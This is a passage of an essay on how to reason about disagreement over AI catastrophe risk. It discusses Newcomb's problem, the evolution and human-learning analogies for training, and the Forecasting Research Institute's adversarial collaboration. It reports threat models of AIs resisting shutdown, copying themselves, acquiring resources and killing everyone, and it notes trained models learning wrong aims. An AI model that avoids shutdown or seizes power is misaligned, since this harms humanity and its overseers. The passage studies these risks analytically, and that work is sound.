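The equal-weight view might also seem to leave us with no firm opinions on anything controversial. Elga replies that in disputes like the one over abortion, the two sides disagree about so many connected questions that neither would have considered the other a peer beforehand. The same could be true of superintelligence, where people also disagree about how language models work and how companies behave. But this reply makes it easy to dismiss anyone who disagrees with you often enough, so a group whose members share many mistakes could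 use it to ignore everyone else.

### Allowing for a flawed argument

An intuition can also conflict with an argument. Someone may calculate that a disaster has a one-in-a-million chance of happening and still feel uneasy. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg point out that the unease may be reasonable, because the argument could be wrong. If X is the disaster and A is "the argument is sound", then:

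P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Here P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. Suppose a sound argument would give a risk of one in a million. There is a 5% chance that the argument is unsound, in which case the risk is 10%:

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 ≈ 0.005

The risk is about 0.5%, or 5,000 times the figure in the argument, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed. Refining the calculation until it gave one in a billion would therefore make no practical difference. It would be more useful to check the argument for mistakes, since that could change the estimate substantially.

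Careful experts do make such mistakes. Physicists correctly calculated that the first atomic bomb would not set fire to the atmosphere, but the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would contribute almost nothing. It exploded in 1954 with about two and a half times the expected force.

The rule needs a defensible figure for the risk if the argument fails. Otherwise a worrier could use the rule to inflate any risk, and one might object that the 10% in the example was arbitrary. The figure should be roughly what we would have believed if we had never heard the argument. For the fear that a new toaster will destroy the earth, that figure is negligible, so the risk stays negligible even if the manufacturer's safety argument is worthless. For superintelligence, people disagree about the figure, and we can't use the rule to settle that disagreement.

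The rule also lowers the probabilities that come from arguments for expecting disaster. Suppose an argument, if sound, makes disaster 99% likely, and we would put the chance at 5% if it were unsound. If the argument has a 50% chance of being sound, the total probability of disaster is 52%.

### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published this puzzle in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. A being that predicts people's choices almost perfectly puts two boxes in front of you. A clear box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains $1 million if the being predicted you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted you would take both. The being has already made its prediction and filled the boxes. Should you take both boxes, or just the opaque one?

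If the being is right 99% of the time, people who take only the opaque box get $990,000 on average, and people who take both get $11,000. That seems to be a conclusive reason to take one box. But the money is already in the opaque box or it isn't. Either way, taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more than taking one, which also seems to be a conclusive reason to take both.

Nozick reported that almost everyone he asked found the answer to Newcomb's problem obvious, but they divided almost evenly, and many thought the other half was "just being silly". Professional philosophers are still divided. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey, 31% favoured taking both boxes and 21% taking one. In 2020 the figures were 39% and 31%. Most of the others took no side, often because they didn't know the problem well enough.

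On the equal-weight view, a philosopher who considers other philosophers her peers shouldn't be very confident of either answer to Newcomb's problem. In the 2009 survey, specialists in decision theory were less evenly split than philosophers overall, with 61% for two boxes and 26% for one. They may understand the problem better, or they may have learned the same theory from the same teachers.

Someone looking for reflective equilibrium would find a principle behind each intuition and test it on other cases. In Newcomb's problem, evidential decision theory favours taking one box because it tells you to do whatever would be the best news about how things will turn out. Causal decision theory tells you to do whatever will have the best effects, so it favours taking both. Now suppose a gene causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Evidential decision theory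 seems to tell you not to smoke, because smoking is evidence that you have the gene. Most people find it absurd to give up smoking when doing so wouldn't protect you.

Causal decision theory also gives advice that seems wrong in some cases. Andy Egan imagines a button that kills all psychopaths. You would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but not enough to die for it, and you think only a psychopath would press the button. You are fairly sure that you aren't one, so causal decision theory seems to recommend pressing it, which strikes most people as a terrible idea. Yudkowsky and Soares have proposed a third theory, under which you should take one box and also smoke, but critics have found cases where its advice seems absurd too. Philosophers have learned which counterintuitive conclusions follow from each principle, but they don't agree on which ones to accept.

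Intuitively, people also seem to give some weight to both principles. Nozick pointed out in 1993 that if the clear box contains only $1, many people who would normally take both boxes start to waver. If it contains $900,000, people who would normally take one box waver. Neither principle alone explains this, since causal decision theory still favours taking both boxes at $1 and evidential decision theory still favours taking one at $900,000.

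The strangeness of the predictor in Newcomb's problem doesn't show which intuition is mistaken, because each side can use it to give a plausible explanation of the other's error. One-boxers can say that the two-boxing intuition comes from a world in which nobody could predict us so well, so a choice made now told us very little about what was already in a box. Two-boxers can say that in ordinary life, when a choice reliably goes with a reward, the choice usually causes the reward, and that one-boxers carry over the habit of making such choices to a case where the choice has no effect on what is in the box.

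Newcomb's problem can teach us something even if a near-perfect predictor seems strange, because the predictor doesn't have to be nearly perfect. If an old friend could guess your choice 60% of the time, taking one box would bring $600,000 on average and taking both $401,000. Taking one box has the higher average whenever the accuracy is above 50.05%. If people would take one box with a near-perfect predictor but not with the friend, their intuition depends on something other than the averages. Even a near-perfect predictor would be ordinary for a computer program. For example, the program that beat KataGo had a copy of KataGo and could use it to predict KataGo's replies.

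Weighting the intuitions by reliability doesn't help much, because the two sides disagree about what counts as success. One-boxers point out that they end up rich. Two-boxers reply that the being rewards people for being irrational, and that each one-boxer would have received $1,000 more by taking both boxes.

William MacAskill has suggested that people who are unsure which theory is right should also consider the stakes. If someone is 90% sure that they should take both boxes, their expected gain from taking both is 90% of $1,000, or $900. But there is a 10% chance that evidential decision theory is right and taking both costs $979,000 on average, which is an expected loss of $97,900. They should therefore take one box. This method resembles the rule for flawed arguments and has a similar weakness. It assumes that gains under the two theories are comparable, which a committed two-boxer may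 deny.

### Two analogies for training an AI

People sometimes have conflicting intuitions about AI because they compare it to different things. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to biological evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but it produced people who like ice cream and use contraception. This would have been hard to predict from what evolution was selecting for, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect the aims that training gives an AI to be just as hard to predict.

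Barnett and colleagues think human learning is a better comparison than evolution. Evolution can change only the genome, which contains very little information compared with a brain and nothing that an animal learns during its life. This is like designing a learning program and then having no control over what it learns. Gradient descent directly adjusts the numbers that determine a network's behaviour, which is more like how learning adjusts the connections in a brain. They expect this to make the results much more predictable. They give the example that someone who grows up in a culture where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably think so too.

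The difference in what gets adjusted weakens the comparison with evolution. But training may lack something that human learning has. Children are born with evolved feelings, such as shame and a wish for approval, that affect what they take from their upbringing. A network starts without these, though it may pick up something similar from human text. The lending example is also less reassuring than it looks, because medieval merchants lived in a culture that condemned interest, and many of them disguised it as a currency exchange.

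Comparing the two pictures for overall resemblance won't settle which is better. We need facts about the features that matter:

| Finding | Analogy it would favour |
|---|---|
| Models abandon their apparent aims when they get options they never had in training | Evolution |
| More capable models depart further from what their developers rewarded | Evolution |
| Developers can predict behaviour in new situations from the training data | Human learning |
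| Correcting a fault in a few situations also corrects it in very different ones | Human learning |

The results so far are mixed. The game-playing AI that went right instead of looking for the coin had learned the wrong aim, as the comparison with evolution would suggest, but a small change to its training corrected it. Few people would have predicted that training a model on insecure code would make it behave badly in other areas, though the bad behaviour had a recognisable pattern. If both sides wrote down what they expected before researchers trained the next model, we would learn more from the results than from adding detail to either analogy.

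We also need to know whether developers would see a fault in time to correct it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a gap between AIs too weak to resist correction and AIs that would succeed if they tried to kill everyone, so any solution has to work the first time. Barnett and colleagues expect many stages in between, with AIs that are like Microsoft in being hard to switch off but unable to take over the world easily. They think people could observe and fix problems at each stage, as they have from GPT-1 to GPT-5. Gradual progress helps only if the faults that matter later are visible earlier, and the two sides disagree about whether they would be.

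People who can't choose between the analogies can weight each one by how likely they think it is to be the better guide. Suppose someone gives the comparison with human learning a 70% chance and the comparison with evolution a 30% chance, and thinks the risk of catastrophe is 2% if the first is the better guide and 40% if the second is. The overall risk is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 40%, or 13.4%, and most of it comes from the analogy they consider less likely to be the better guide.

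A commenter on the essay by Barnett and colleagues doubts that the choice matters so much. One human who became superintelligent could also be a disaster, because that person would have preferences others don't share. Even if AIs learn much as people do, we still have to ask what someone with ordinary human motives would do with so much power.

### What happened when opposed sides worked together

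In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why, and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes one that the Forecasting Research Institute ran with 22 participants in April and May 2023. Eleven were sceptics who had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. Nine of these were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The other 11 were AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject well, whom the institute expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. The institute defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

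Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other side and had to summarise that person's views. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls. Participants and staff also produced about 250 ideas for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates of the long-term risk.

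| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Even this small convergence owed little to the discussions. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of the six gave the response of governments and the public to AI as the reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians were starting to talk about regulation. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them. (Another corrected a typing error.)

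If each side had treated the other as peers, both would have moved much further, but where they met would have depended on how they averaged their estimates. The ordinary average of 0.10% and 25% is about 12.6%. The geometric mean of the odds, which treats every tenfold difference in the odds equally, gives about 1.8%. "Split the difference" is therefore incomplete advice when two estimates are this far apart.

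Rosenberg and colleagues found that both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. Disagreement about whether very capable AI will arrive doesn't seem to explain it either, since both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They differed on how common dangerous goals would be, how hard it would be for an AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. They also disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant expected this in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450.

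The gap was much smaller for a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or very low human well-being, with a median of 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. Part of the original dispute was therefore about when harm would come and what form it would take. In the comments on *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (2024), a summary by the same team, Ryan Greenblatt said that his estimates were close to the concerned group's, except that he thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general. But the definitions don't explain the whole disagreement, since the concerned group still gave a 32% chance of AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, and the sceptics gave 1%.

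One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average. The sceptics mostly distrusted theoretical arguments but would take such a demonstration seriously, and the concerned group would worry less if years went by without one. Of the other questions, the concerned group found those about progress in alignment research most informative, while the sceptics favoured those about lethal technologies and AIs that sought power.

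The low figure of 5% is partly unavoidable. According to the summary, if people knew of a single question likely to remove most of their disagreement, they would probably disagree less already. The figure also depends on participants predicting how they will change their minds, which may be harder than it sounds.

One very informative question for both groups was whether people on their own side would change their estimates by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because participants would assume their allies had learned something new. That is a reasonable way to use other people's opinions, but it suggests that participants treated their allies as peers much more readily than they did their opponents.

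### Months of persuasion in the 2022 tournament

The collaboration followed up on the institute's 2022 tournament, in which participants also tried to persuade each other. The median AI expert there put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side changed the other's views much in four months of discussion, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

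The economist Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people who start with the same prior probabilities must have identical current probabilities if those current probabilities and their rationality are common knowledge among them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* questions how far this result applies to practical disagreements, especially because real people don't start with identical priors.

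Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on distant questions, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. Their evidence is that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, and overestimated how worried others were. The overestimate is a sign of projection. The difference between short- and long-term forecasts is weaker evidence, because anyone who expects danger only from much more capable systems would forecast the same way. Fatigue may also have contributed, since some participants later said that the discussion was spread over too many questions and that people had lost energy by the time the two groups met.

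People often fail to change an opponent's mind, even when both sides can run experiments together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported some change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group said they had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did.

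### What kinds of premise people disagree about

We can also look for the source of a disagreement without bringing the two sides together. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first released December 2025) used language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI in almost 500 episodes. Two models separately broke each guest's reasoning into premises, and a third compared their work and produced a final version. The study sorted the premises into five types: claims about present or past facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and value judgments.

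For existential risk, they compared 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones, pair by pair, and looked for the root disagreements, which would remain even if the others were resolved. They then compared each premise type's share of the root disagreements with its share of all premises to see which types caused a disproportionate amount of conflict.

| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of premises |
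|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Factual | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value judgment | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both consider human extinction unacceptable. According to the analysis, they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether other AIs could make it possible to recover from a catastrophic failure. The guests' causal explanations also resemble the two analogies for training. Some optimists argued that AI will lack dangerous drives because people design it and it doesn't evolve, while many pessimists described a superintelligence whose goals leave no room for humans.

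About a third of the disagreements about AI companions were over values, a larger share than elsewhere in the study. One guest pointed to evidence that chatbots reduce loneliness. Another accepted the evidence but doubted that comfort from an artificial partner was the kind of good that mattered. This part of the study was small, so the difference could be due to chance.

The guests on one podcast don't represent everyone, and people may leave their values unstated. Koçak and colleagues tried to account for unstated values by having the models fill in missing premises, and the models supplied 42.5% of the value judgments in the data. Two human reviewers fully accepted 196 of 200 reconstructed chains of reasoning, but they checked only how well the models had reconstructed each guest's argument, not whether the models had correctly identified where two guests disagreed.

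If the main result is right, compromising on values would do little to settle the dispute about existential risk, and evidence could do more. Koçak and colleagues say that forecasts can change as evidence comes in and that research can narrow causal disagreements. But the participants in the adversarial collaboration expected little such progress by 2030, because many of their causal disagreements were about AIs that may not exist by then.

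The five types of premise also leave out how much people trust theoretical arguments with many steps. Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that the concerned participants were more willing to rely on them, while the sceptics doubted that they were much use for forecasting. Two people could accept every premise of an argument as probable and still differ in how far they trust its conclusion. In Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's rule, they would differ on P(A), the probability that the argument is sound. People could investigate this disagreement directly by collecting long theoretical arguments from other fields and checking how often their conclusions turned out to be true.
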